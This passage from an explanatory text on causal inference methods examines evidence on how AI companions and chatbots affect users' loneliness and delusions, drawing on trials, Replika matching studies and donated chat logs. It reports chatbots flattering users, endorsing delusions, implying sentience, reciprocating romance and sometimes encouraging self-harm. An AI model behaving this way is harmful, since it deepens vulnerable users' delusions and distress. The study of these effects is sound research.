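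In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. As a rough calculation, suppose giving up AI had no effect, and about 12 in every 100 people would finish if placed in the two-week group but leave if placed in the control group. Their absence from the control group's results would produce the whole 0.10 difference if their loneliness had fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the other finishers, since 0.7 × 12/86 ≈ 0.10. That gap is large, so dropout alone is unlikely to explain the effect, but it could account for part of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave, though that correction works only for characteristics they had recorded.

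*Living with AI Companions* lost 62.9% of its participants, often because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. The researchers therefore estimated each person's chance of returning, partly from how many earlier studies they had completed on the platform, and included that estimate in their models. This can correct the results if the number of earlier studies affects whether people return but is not otherwise related to their wellbeing.

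Repeated questions can change the answers too. A person who is asked every Friday whether they are sad to stop talking to an agent may start to see it as something they could miss. Daily questions about how many people someone has seen may prompt them to see more. Asking both arms the same questions may not be a sufficient safeguard when one arm has just lost its AI and has free time to fill. Even that safeguard is missing when a month of conversations is compared with a single session, because the month also included many more questionnaires.

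Participants can also use other chatbots during the trial. Someone assigned a cold agent may confide in a warm one, which makes the two arms more alike. If 30% of the cold agent's users did this and got the full effect of warmth, a true difference of 6 points in separation distress would shrink to 4.2. Blocking chatbots helps, but the browser extension Zhao and colleagues used worked only in Chrome. They could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device on the participant's account, but they relied on participants' honesty about using other assistants on a phone. Of the participants in the two-week group who finished, 81% complied fully.

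If a developer updates the agent during a trial, all arms usually get the update at the same time, so the comparison between arms stays fair but describes a mixture of two agents. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running a fixed model themselves. A panel study has no parallel arm that gets the same update. *Living with AI Companions* could not establish whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during the study, and such a change could shift use and wellbeing together.

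The people of most concern are the least likely to take part. Zhao and colleagues accepted only users who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who could not bear to. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the British population on age, gender and race, and note that the results may not hold for vulnerable users. Even if such users do take part, an average can hide harm to them. If a warm agent lowered the emotional health of one participant in 200 by a full standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.005 standard deviations, well within the trial's interval of −0.05 to 0.05.

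## Matched comparison groups

People who would never join a trial still use AI agents, and many of them have records of how they were doing before they started. Investigators can later use those records for matching, which means building a comparison group of non-users who looked just as likely to become users.

Hardly anyone has an exact counterpart on fifty traits at once, so investigators usually reduce the traits to a propensity score, the probability that a person with traits *x* becomes a user:

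e(*x*) = Pr(user | *x*)

They estimate the score from the data, sort people into strata with similar scores, and compare users with non-users inside each stratum. The average of those differences, weighted by the number of users in each stratum, estimates the agent's effect on the people who used it.

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 tenants talked to a companion agent for six months, and the investigator knows only how distressed they were beforehand.

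| Earlier distress | Users | Non-users | Propensity score | Users' later loneliness | Non-users' later loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 300 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Low | 300 | 700 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The raw gap in loneliness between users and non-users is 1.7 points, but within each stratum it is 0.5. The other 1.2 points arise because distressed tenants were more likely to use the agent and would have been lonelier anyway. If users and non-users in the same stratum don't differ in any other relevant way, the agent added half a point. This estimate also depends on a good measure of earlier distress. If many of the non-users were rated on an unusually bad day, they will seem to recover faster than the users in their stratum because of regression to the mean, and the agent will seem to have kept its users lonely.

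*Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* notes that when a score combines many traits, people with equal scores can still be quite different. A recently divorced man and a contented gadget enthusiast may both score 0.6. Investigators therefore check the balance of each trait separately. They use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. For high distress in the example, the difference is 0.4/0.46 ≈ 0.87 before matching and zero within the strata.

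### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used matching to study Replika, an AI companion app. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the app's main Reddit forum, and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The three control groups came from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and forums about films and cute animals. The third group had never posted about AI assistants, so Yuan and colleagues gave its members placebo dates, spread over time in the same way as the Replika users' first posts.

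The researchers matched people on how much they posted, the words they used, and how much of their earlier writing showed signs of grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. After they removed people without close enough counterparts, 1,984 Replika users remained in 70 strata. The results leave out 43% of the Replika users, probably including some whose histories made them especially likely to seek a companion.

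The largest standardised difference fell from 0.42 to 0.23, below the usual limit of 0.25. That limit is generous, because if a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with later loneliness, a difference of 0.23 in that trait produces a gap in loneliness of about 0.12 standard deviations. This is slightly more than the effect of giving up AI for two weeks in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues also compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

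(users after − users before) − (controls after − controls before)

The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the groups, including unrecorded ones. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the relative difference between the matched groups, and the second is the difference-in-differences estimate, presumably in percentage points of a person's posts. An asterisk marks statistically significant figures.

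| Posts that express | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91%\*, +0.58\* | +106%\*, +0.58\* | +63%\*, +0.44\* |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52%\*, +1.39\* | +28%\*, +0.95\* | +38%\*, +0.61\* |
| Depression | +6%\*, +1.28\* | −5%, +1.83\* | +15%\*, +1.67\* |
| Anxiety | +2%, +0.68\* | −20%\*, +0.28 | +10%, +0.54\* |

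The results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts point in the same direction with every control group, but the direction of other results depends on the group. For example, Replika users' posting frequency fell relative to chatbot users and people who didn't post about AI, but rose relative to voice-assistant users.

The main weakness is using a person's first post about Replika as the starting date. They may have used the app for months before posting, and may have posted because something had gone wrong. In early 2023, Replika's developer abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app, which upset many users. If some of them joined a forum to complain, their distress would count as an effect of using Replika, although losing the companion had caused it.

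The text measure adds another problem, because the posts after the starting date appear to include those in the Replika forums. In one post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase, a person who has been losing friends asks whether Replika could help with the loneliness. If this was the writer's first post in the forum, a classifier would detect loneliness after the starting date even though the writer had apparently not started using the app.

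Difference-in-differences also can't remove the effect of an event shortly before a person starts. Suppose 2% of a man's posts sound lonely until his partner leaves, and then 8% do for six months. If he joins the Replika forum one month after the break-up, his average is 2.5% in the year before joining and 4.5% in the year after, a rise of two points even if Replika has no effect on him. If such a history were 25 percentage points more common among Replika users than among their controls, it would produce a difference of 0.5 points, about the size of the estimates for loneliness. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but this check can easily miss a change in the last few weeks. They acknowledge that they can't rule out such life events.

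They also interviewed 18 separately recruited American users of companion apps. One no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. Another used a companion to rehearse conversations with a friend because their real ones kept fizzling out. A third had lost a partner and set up a companion that resembled her. The first account suggests how an agent could make someone lonelier, while the third describes a loss that came before the agent. The interviews therefore illustrate both explanations of the Reddit results but can't show how common either is.

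### Different users or different agents

Matching can reveal an agent's effect only if the groups had different agents, or if one group had none. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used matching for another purpose, to compare Reddit users who posted in different kinds of forums. The treatment group was 1,166 users with at least 100 posts in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. The controls came from forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and DIY. Matching on number of posts, psychological vocabulary and the general meaning of what people wrote left 18,596 controls in six strata and reduced the average standardised difference between the groups from 0.30 to 0.10.

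Each simulated user was GPT-5-nano imitating a real person, based on five of that person's old posts. Each one talked to GPT-5 and to small Llama and Qwen models for 34 turns. A classifier scored the language from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts from the delusion-related forums. With GPT-5, the treatment group's score averaged 0.75 and rose by 0.021 a turn, while the controls' averaged 0.37 and fell by 0.013 a turn. The results with the other two models were nearly the same.

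Both groups talked to the same agents, so this comparison shows which users' conversations drift towards delusional language but cannot show whether the agents caused the drift. A simulated user built from five posts about being watched may write more and more about being watched, whoever answers. The slopes were similar for three quite different agents, which fits that explanation because GPT-5-nano played the user each time. However, all three agents may also have encouraged users to the same extent. Having the same simulated users talk to a deliberately dull partner would help to distinguish these explanations.

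The groups also differed in ways that matching didn't address. Shimgekar and colleagues adapted some of the control conversations from public collections of real chats with AI. The classifier was trained on the forums that defined the groups, so its output may partly reflect the subject of a conversation rather than the strength of anyone's belief.

Another experiment in the same paper did compare agents. Before each reply, the agent received the classifier's score for the user's latest message. The treatment group's scores then fell by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn instead of rising. This comparison estimates a policy effect, because the same kind of simulated user talked to an agent that followed a different rule. It is better evidence that the agent's behaviour matters, at least for simulated users. But the agent was reacting to the same score that the researchers used to judge the result, and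 it could have lowered that score by changing to a harmless subject. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ordinary agent was worse than no conversation.

### Distress at turn five

In the Replika study, exposure was a single event. In a conversation, the agent makes a series of moves, and each may depend on the user's state. The agent's earlier moves partly cause the tenant's distress at turn five, and that distress partly shapes the agent's later moves.

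Suppose an agent asks a random half of 2,000 tenants a probing question early on. The question distresses some of them. Later the agent asks another probing question to 80% of the tenants who seemed distressed at turn five and 20% of those who seemed calm. The table shows how many tenants follow each path and how lonely they are at the end.

| Early question | State at turn five | Late question | No late question |
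|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Distressed (600) | 480 tenants, loneliness 6 | 120 tenants, loneliness 5 |
| Yes | Calm (400) | 80 tenants, loneliness 3 | 320 tenants, loneliness 2 |
| No | Distressed (200) | 160 tenants, loneliness 6 | 40 tenants, loneliness 5 |
| No | Calm (800) | 160 tenants, loneliness 3 | 640 tenants, loneliness 2 |

Average loneliness is 5.6 among the 560 tenants who got both questions and 2.2 among the 680 who got neither. The gap of 3.4 points, which isn't adjusted for distress at turn five, overstates the effect of the questions because the agent picked out distressed tenants for the late question.

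Matching on distress at turn five gives a gap of exactly 1 point among both distressed and calm tenants. This gap is too small because the early question harms tenants by making them distressed at turn five, and comparing only tenants in the same state leaves out that harm.

The correct answer is in between. If the agent asked everyone both questions, 60% of tenants would be distressed at turn five, and average loneliness would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. If it asked neither, 20% would be distressed, and the average would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. The two questions together therefore add 4.8 − 2.6 = 2.2 points.

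*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that matching on a state the agent has influenced can also create a false association. Suppose some tenants have had a break-up that the log doesn't mention. A tenant who is distressed at turn five without being asked the early question probably has another reason, such as the break-up, that will still be there at the end. Among distressed tenants, the early question will then appear to reduce later loneliness.

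### Robins's g-methods

The epidemiologist James Robins developed a family of methods for this problem, known as g-methods. One of them, g-computation, generalises the calculation that gave 4.8 and 2.6. If *L* is the state at turn five, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the early and late moves, the average outcome under those moves is

E[Y(*a*₀, *a*₁)] = Σₗ E[Y | *a*₀, *L* = *l*, *a*₁] × Pr(*L* = *l* | *a*₀)

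The first term is the average outcome of tenants who followed a given path. The second is how often the early move leads to each state at turn five. The formula leaves out how often the agent made the late move in each state, the factor that distorted the raw comparison.

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same result by weighting each tenant by one divided by the probability of the moves they received. In the example, only the late move needs a weight, because a coin toss decided the early one. The 480 distressed tenants who got both questions had an 80% chance of getting the second, so each counts as 1.25 people, or 600 in all. The 80 calm tenants who got both had a 20% chance, so each counts as five, or 400 in all. Their weighted average is (600 × 6 + 400 × 3)/1,000 = 4.8, as before. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* shows that the two formulas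 are equivalent.

*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) gives an example with a million invented HIV patients. Their doctors decide whether to give a second round of treatment after seeing how much virus remains. The true effect of two rounds is to raise a count of immune cells by 50.0. The estimated effect is 60.9 if the analysis ignores the amount of virus, 42.6 if it adjusts for it in the ordinary way, and 50.0 if it uses g-methods.

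These methods require the conditions that Fresh and Shin set for a message effect to hold at every move. Among users with the same recorded history, the agent's choice must be as good as random, and each move under study must have been possible. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and Robins, stresses that researchers cannot tell from the data whether an observational study is free of unmeasured confounding.

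Real conversations have too many possible histories to tabulate, so g-computation relies on statistical models of how users change. Naimi and colleagues point out that an error in any of these models can bias the result. Weighting multiplies the probabilities of successive moves, so a tenant who received six moves in a row that each had a 20% chance would count as 5⁶ = 15,625 people. A handful of such tenants could determine the result.

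A developer who has saved everything an AI agent received can run it a hundred times from the same point and count how often it asks a probing question, which isn't possible with a doctor. That frequency gives the weights without guesswork, almost as if the developer had run a randomised trial.

This method also makes it easier to handle the difference between disclosure and distress. The agent reacts to what the tenant writes, so the analyst needs to record only what the agent could see at turn five, even if that doesn't reflect how the tenant felt. Suppose 60% of tenants were distressed all along, and the early question only led more of them to say so. Half of the tenants who seemed calm without the early question would then be distressed, and without the late question their final loneliness would average 3.5 instead of 2. The formula now gives 4.8 − (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3.5) = 1. This is correct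 because the early question did no harm, so the only effect is that of the late question. The method works only if the final loneliness score comes from a questionnaire and not from the chat.

### Crisis counsellors

Human counsellors also adapt to their clients, and nobody can rerun their conversations. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied a service that counsels people in crisis by text message. Its counsellors used more positive language in conversations that clients rated as helpful. Positive language may help people, or counsellors may sound more cheerful with clients who are easier to help.

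The service lets counsellors choose their shifts but assigns clients to them at random within each shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counsellors who had worked the same shifts, so that counsellors wouldn't look better just because they worked quiet afternoons instead of difficult nights.

Random assignment doesn't stop a counsellor's behaviour from depending on the client, so the researchers also measured each counsellor's behaviour in the even-numbered conversations and outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. A counsellor who happens to get several cheerful clients in one half will seem both positive and effective there, but that luck won't carry over to the other half as a lasting habit would.

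They applied this to the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. The link between positive language and good ratings largely disappeared, as did a strong link between a conversation's length and whether it ended properly. The second link was close to circular, because a client who stops replying both shortens the conversation and keeps it from ending properly. Counsellors who wrote longer messages or echoed their clients' words still got better ratings.

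These habits predicted which of two counsellors on a shift would get better ratings 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a simulation that gave every conversation to the quarter of counsellors with the best predicted ratings, ratings improved in 74% of shifts. But clients rated only 29% of conversations, and those who did may differ from the rest.

The study estimates the effect of assigning a client to a counsellor with a certain habit. Counsellors who echo their clients may also be more experienced or more patient, so the habit itself may not be what helps. The same caveat would apply to agents.

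A company that randomly sends users to different versions of its agent could copy the design. It would measure how often each version alarms users in half of that version's conversations, and how lonely users are after the other half. But the crisis service had thousands of counsellors, while a company may have only five versions, which will differ in many ways besides how often they alarm users. The two halves must also be independent. Clients seldom returned to the crisis service, but users of companion agents return every day, so the same lonely person could appear in both halves and affect both the measured behaviour and the measured outcome.

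### Vulnerability that nobody recorded

The log doesn't record everything that makes a user vulnerable, so matched groups may still differ in unrecorded traits. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded trait would have to be to explain the result. In the first example, matched users were 0.5 points lonelier than non-users. If a recent break-up adds 2.5 points of loneliness, a break-up rate 20 percentage points higher among users than among non-users in the same stratum would explain the whole gap, because 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

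For outcomes that either happen or don't, epidemiologists often report an E-value. If users are RR times as likely as matched non-users to become dependent, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If users are twice as likely as non-users to become dependent, the E-value is 3.4. An unrecorded trait could then explain the result only if it was linked to both use and dependence by risk ratios of about 3.4, or more weakly to one and more strongly to the other. Treating the 63% difference in lonely posts between Replika users and people who didn't post about AI as a ratio of 1.63 gives an E-value of about 2.6, though this is only a rough guide because the outcome was a share of posts. Still, it seems quite possible that a recent break-up or bereavement is 2.6 times as common among people who join a Replika forum, and that it raises the share of lonely posts by the same factor.

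Negative control outcomes, which the agent can't have changed, can reveal hidden differences between the groups, as they do with simulated users. The investigator could compare the groups' loneliness ratings from three months before the first conversation, provided that these weren't used in the matching. If users were already lonelier than the comparison group, the matching didn't account for some difference between them.

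Another option is to compare users with people who had the same reasons for seeking an agent but never got one. If tenants on a companion app's waiting list also end up half a point lonelier than matched non-users, the half-point difference among users probably comes from whatever led them to sign up, unless the wait itself upset people. The voice-assistant users in the Replika study only partly serve this purpose, since people rarely buy a smart speaker because they are lonely. A waiting-list comparison can also account for the effect of a break-up just before sign-up, which a loneliness rating from three months earlier would miss.

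## Time order in real chat logs

An investigator often has only a transcript, with no trial, no comparison group and no way to rerun the agent. The transcript does record the order of the messages, and a cause has to come before its effect.

### Prediction beyond the user's own history

The order of messages alone proves little about cause, because a user in a bad state tends to stay in it. After one message expressing loneliness, the tenant would probably write another whatever the agent replied. A better test is whether the agent's messages help predict the user's next message, given what the user wrote before.

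Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, built a definition of causality on this idea for use in economics. One series of measurements, Y, causes another, X, if the past of both predicts X better than the past of X alone:

σ²(X | past X, past Y) < σ²(X | past X)

Suppose an analyst predicts the loneliness in each of a tenant's messages from the tenant's earlier messages, and the prediction errors have a variance (σ²) of 4.0. If adding information on how alarming the agent's earlier messages were reduces the variance to 3.6, the alarming messages "Granger-cause" the loneliness. If the tenant's earlier loneliness also improves predictions of how alarming the agent's messages are, there is feedback.

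Granger causality is weaker than causation because it concerns only prediction. Ideally, it compares predictions made from all the information in the universe, with and without the suspected cause. Analysts have only a few series, and Granger warned that leaving out a relevant one can produce spurious causality. Suppose a landlord's email leads a tenant to ask the agent about eviction, and the agent replies with a warning. The email also leaves the tenant feeling alone an hour later. Without the email in the data, the warning will predict the loneliness even though it didn't cause it.

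The test can also miss a real cause. A series that can be predicted exactly from its own past adds no information, so it can't Granger-cause anything. An agent that flattered the user in every message would therefore appear to have no influence, however much harm the flattery did. Granger also noted that one-way influence can look like feedback when measurements are too far apart. Analyses that count messages instead of minutes treat the forty-minute gap before the tenant's ninth message the same as a ten-second gap.

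### Nineteen donated histories

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Some participants volunteered through a survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which they defined as apparently sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed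 the chatbot's sentience. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and a message received the code if it scored at least 7 or 9, depending on the cutoff. Averaged across participants, chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, endorsed a delusion in 29% and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and chatbots responded by discouraging self-harm or pointing to help 56% of the time and by encouraging or facilitating self-harm about 10% of the time.

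Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. These comparisons don't adjust for what the user had written earlier, and someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot would keep writing anyway. The researchers describe the results as correlations.

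Many participants also seem to have had an existing vulnerability. For 15 of the 19 participants, the classifier found at least five messages in which the user reported a mental health diagnosis, including self-diagnoses. This count is unreliable because human raters rejected four of the ten diagnosis labels they checked.

### Four pathways

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, applied Granger's idea to 390,447 messages from the same 19 people's chats. They wanted to know whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusional statements, or whether users drive the process and chatbots only echo them. Their model has four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones.

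Each message that endorses a delusion adds to an influence that then fades. For a user's message at turn *t*, the model is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ₜ + β₂z₂ₜ

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The baseline α applies when there is no recent influence, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's endorsements, and z₂ is that of the user's own. The β coefficients set the strength of each. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Every influence follows the rule

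zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

where uₜ is the number of new endorsements since the previous message by the party being influenced, and λ sets how quickly the influence fades. The half-life is ln(2)/λ, counted in that party's messages. Baselines and coefficients differ between people, and all influences return to zero when a new conversation starts.

To test whether the chatbot's endorsements matter, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference gives a chi-squared statistic of 2,988.49. It has three degrees of freedom because the smaller model lacks three parameters: the pathway's average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its rate of decay. If the smaller model is correct, the probability of a value this large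 is below 0.001.

The statistic is very large partly because there are 180,921 user messages. On average, the full model gave the labels that actually occurred a probability about 0.8% higher than the smaller model did. The chatbot's endorsements help predict what the user writes next, but only slightly for any one message.

### What one endorsement adds

Under the rule for *z*, an endorsement fades once before it has any effect, so its effect on the next message is smaller than the coefficient. For the pathway from chatbot to user, the average coefficient is 1.25 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.61) and λ is 0.86. One endorsement therefore adds 1.25 × e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.53 to the log-odds of the user's next message. For an average participant with no other recent influence, the chance that this message endorses a delusion rises from 4.8% to 7.9%. Using 1.25 without accounting for the fading would wrongly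 give 15.1%.

The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to all four pathways.

| Pathway | Average coefficient | Half-life (messages) | Log-odds added to the next message | Chance that it endorses a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 4.8% → 7.9% |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 7.1% → 21.2% |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 4.8% → 9.8% |
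| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.1% → 16.6% |

If neither the user nor the chatbot endorses a delusion again, the user's chance of endorsing one falls to 6.0% at the second message and 5.3% at the third. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion once before every user message and the user never did, that chance would level off at about 11%.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. Judging by the coefficients, the user's influence is 4.5 times as strong as the chatbot's, but at the next message it is only 2.4 times as strong. The chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two by the third message, but by then it is very small, adding only 0.09 to the log-odds compared with 0.06 for the user's.

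Influence can still build up when endorsements come in quick succession. Averaged over all the relevant messages, the chatbot's influence on itself added 1.09 to the log-odds, compared with 0.39 for the user's influence on themselves, 0.38 for the chatbot's on the user and 0.24 for the user's on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on itself also tended to stay high or low for longest, with a detectable correlation over 17 chatbot messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going.

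Experiments suggest that chatbots continue in the manner of their own earlier messages, since rewriting those messages in role-play chats changed the quality of later replies. But this consistency can affect users only if the chatbot's messages influence them, and the evidence for that influence is weaker.

Even if that pathway is causal, it concerns how delusional talk persists, not how it first arose. The model takes each person's baseline as given, and that baseline includes whatever makes them likely to endorse a delusion at the start of a conversation, whether it is an illness or months of earlier flattery. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a fairly harmless belief into a clinically serious one by making the person think about it more and hold it more firmly. To find the first cause, an investigator would have to examine the period before the first delusional message,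 but Moore and colleagues caution that logs often don't contain a user's whole history.

### A rise that drives both parties

Several of the logs cover more than two years, but the model gives each person a single baseline for the whole period. If a user becomes ill partway through, both parties may start endorsing delusions more often, and this shared rise can wrongly appear as influence in the model's estimates.

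Suppose a log contains 1,000 user messages from before the illness and 1,000 from during it. Before the illness, the user and the chatbot each endorse a delusion in 5% of messages. During it, the user does so in 40% and the chatbot in 60%, because the user has filled the chat with new theories. Within each period, no endorsement affects the next message. Yet over the whole log, when the user's last message was not delusional, the next one is delusional 36% of the time if the chatbot has just endorsed a delusion and 12% if it hasn't. The chatbot's endorsement predicts the user's next message because both the user and the chatbot endorse delusions more often during the illness.

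The model by Mehta and colleagues would remove more of this error because it uses more of the user's history than just the last message. But the influence of that history halves every 2.4 messages, so the model takes little account of how the user was doing last week.

Users also help select the chatbot's replies when they regenerate answers. ChatGPT's exported logs keep the alternatives as branches, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one to analyse, normally the one current at export. If a user regenerated a sceptical answer until the chatbot agreed, the chatbot's endorsement would come first in the resulting branch.

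The way participants entered the study could strengthen the pattern further. All 19 had delusions and reported harm, and there are no comparison logs from people who didn't. People may be more likely to blame the chatbot and donate their logs if it praised a theory just before they became convinced of it, while anyone who dismissed the same praise had no reason to take part. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how often users in general develop a delusion after a chatbot endorses an idea.

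Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on this severe, self-selected sample and that, without an experiment, they have only temporal dependence, which is necessary but not sufficient for causation. They modelled only the chatbot's endorsements, not its refusals and corrections, so the baseline for the 4.8% figure includes everything else the chatbot might have written, from firm corrections to unrelated remarks.

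### What the labels measure

The labels record whether a message endorses a delusion, not what the user believes. The classifier is also instructed to count references to earlier delusional beliefs. A user may have held a belief for weeks before writing it down, and an encouraging reply may only lead them to disclose it. Mehta and colleagues point out that the labels also don't measure conviction, distress or clinical state.

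The classifier's labels are also often wrong. In the validation, most of the human raters agreed with 67% of its "delusional" labels on user messages, and it found 80% of the user messages that most raters considered delusional. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75% and 82%. Each pair of figures comes from only 20 messages, and the researchers chose ten of those because the classifier had flagged them, which may make it look better at finding delusions than it is. Of the eight user messages it had not labelled delusional, the raters considered two delusional. If that rate held for the whole corpus, the classifier would miss about 21 delusional messages in every 100 user messages and correctly find about 10. Eight messages are too few to establish or rule out such a failure.

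Human raters find the task difficult too. Their agreement on users' messages was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which examined 185 reports of harm, found similar agreement (0.52) on whether delusions were present.

Mehta and colleagues state that their model treats the labels as free of error. Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding (2007), in *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality*, showed that random errors can make one variable appear to influence another when it does not. If Y drives X and the measurements of Y are noisy, X can appear to drive Y. In one of their simulations, noise completely reversed the apparent direction of influence. Noise can also hide a real influence, so errors in the labels could make the model either overstate or understate influence.

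The same can happen in a chat. Suppose the classifier has labelled 100 user messages as not delusional, but 20 of them are. Suppose also that the chatbot simply mirrors the user, so it endorses a delusion after those 20 messages and not after the other 80. If the user's next message is delusional 60% of the time after the 20 and only 10% of the time after the 80, the chatbot's endorsement will strongly predict the next message, even though it has no effect on the user. It is predictive because it occurs after the delusional messages that the classifier missed.

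The context given to the classifier may also have skewed its labels, though this is inferred from the method and has not been demonstrated. The classifier received each message with the three before it. When the user and chatbot take turns, two of the three messages before a user's message come from the chatbot. The classifier was told to use these earlier messages only when needed to clarify the meaning, but a short reply such as "Yes, exactly, what do we do next?" means little without them. If the chatbot has just announced that the user can see into the future, the classifier may label this reply delusional, but it would not give the same words that label after a neutral message. The chatbot's endorsement would then have changed the label even if it had no effect on the user.

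A small amount of such contamination could matter. If a third of the classifier's positive labels are wrong, about 5 in every 100 user messages are wrongly labeled as delusional. Three extra false labels per 100 messages that follow an endorsement would account for the whole rise from 4.8% to 7.9%. The validation might not reveal this, because the human raters saw the same three preceding messages as the classifier.

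### Checks on the logs

The simplest check is to label the user's messages again without any context. Some short replies would be impossible to interpret alone, so an investigator could also keep the context but replace the chatbot's last message with a neutral one. If many labels change, the classifier has been labeling the user's messages partly based on what the chatbot said. Human raters could label a sample under the same two conditions.

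The investigator could check for a common rise by letting each person's baseline change from week to week and seeing whether the chatbot's apparent influence shrinks. The investigator could also pair a user's messages with the chatbot's messages from a different conversation in the same week. If those predict the user's messages just as accurately as the replies the user was actually answering do, the cause is probably something that affected the whole week.

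Running the analysis on the messages in reverse order can help detect false signs of influence caused by noise, since a real influence should change direction when time is reversed. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) found that a version of this test resisted errors from noise in simulations but could not rule out a hidden common cause.

To address the selection of participants, researchers could compare their logs with those of people who discussed physics theories or AI sentience with the same chatbots at similar length but had no delusional episode. If a chatbot's endorsement predicts the user's next message equally well in both groups, the link is an ordinary feature of conversation, because people tend to continue with whatever was just under discussion. A much stronger link among people who became ill would more strongly suggest that the chatbot played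 a part, though it could also mean that they were already more susceptible.

The most informative check would use a change of model partway through a user's history. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that a hidden common cause can produce the same predictive pattern in every setting, so a stable pattern isn't proof of causation. An intervention that changes part of the system provides a contrast. When a developer replaces a model, the chatbot changes on a date unrelated to any one user's illness. If several users at different stages of their episodes all begin to write fewer delusional messages soon after that date, their illnesses are unlikely to have eased together by coincidence.

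The donated logs could support only a small version of this check. The model is known for 11 of the 19 people, who mostly used GPT-4o, with some later use of GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusional content, but they had too little data to compare the two models. Users who chose when to switch would have to be left out, since a person who is recovering may prefer a more sober model. Distress could also rise after a change even if the new model is safer, because some people are upset at losing a familiar chatbot, as Replika's users were when its developer removed a feature.

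A developer could avoid relying on a single date by using the random variation in its own model's replies. By rerunning the model from saved inputs, it could estimate how likely an endorsement was at each turn. It could then compare users who were equally likely to receive an endorsement, but only some of whom did. If the classifier labelled the users' messages without seeing the chatbot's, neither a slow rise in a user's illness nor a missing label could explain a difference in what they wrote next.

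## Attributing one particular user's state

Trials, matched groups and chat logs show what tends to happen to many users. They address questions about the effects of a cause, such as whether remarks like the one about the sister make people dependent. A lawyer acting for the tenant would ask the narrower question of whether that remark made this tenant dependent. This is a question about the cause of an effect, and it comes up when both the remark and the dependence have already occurred.

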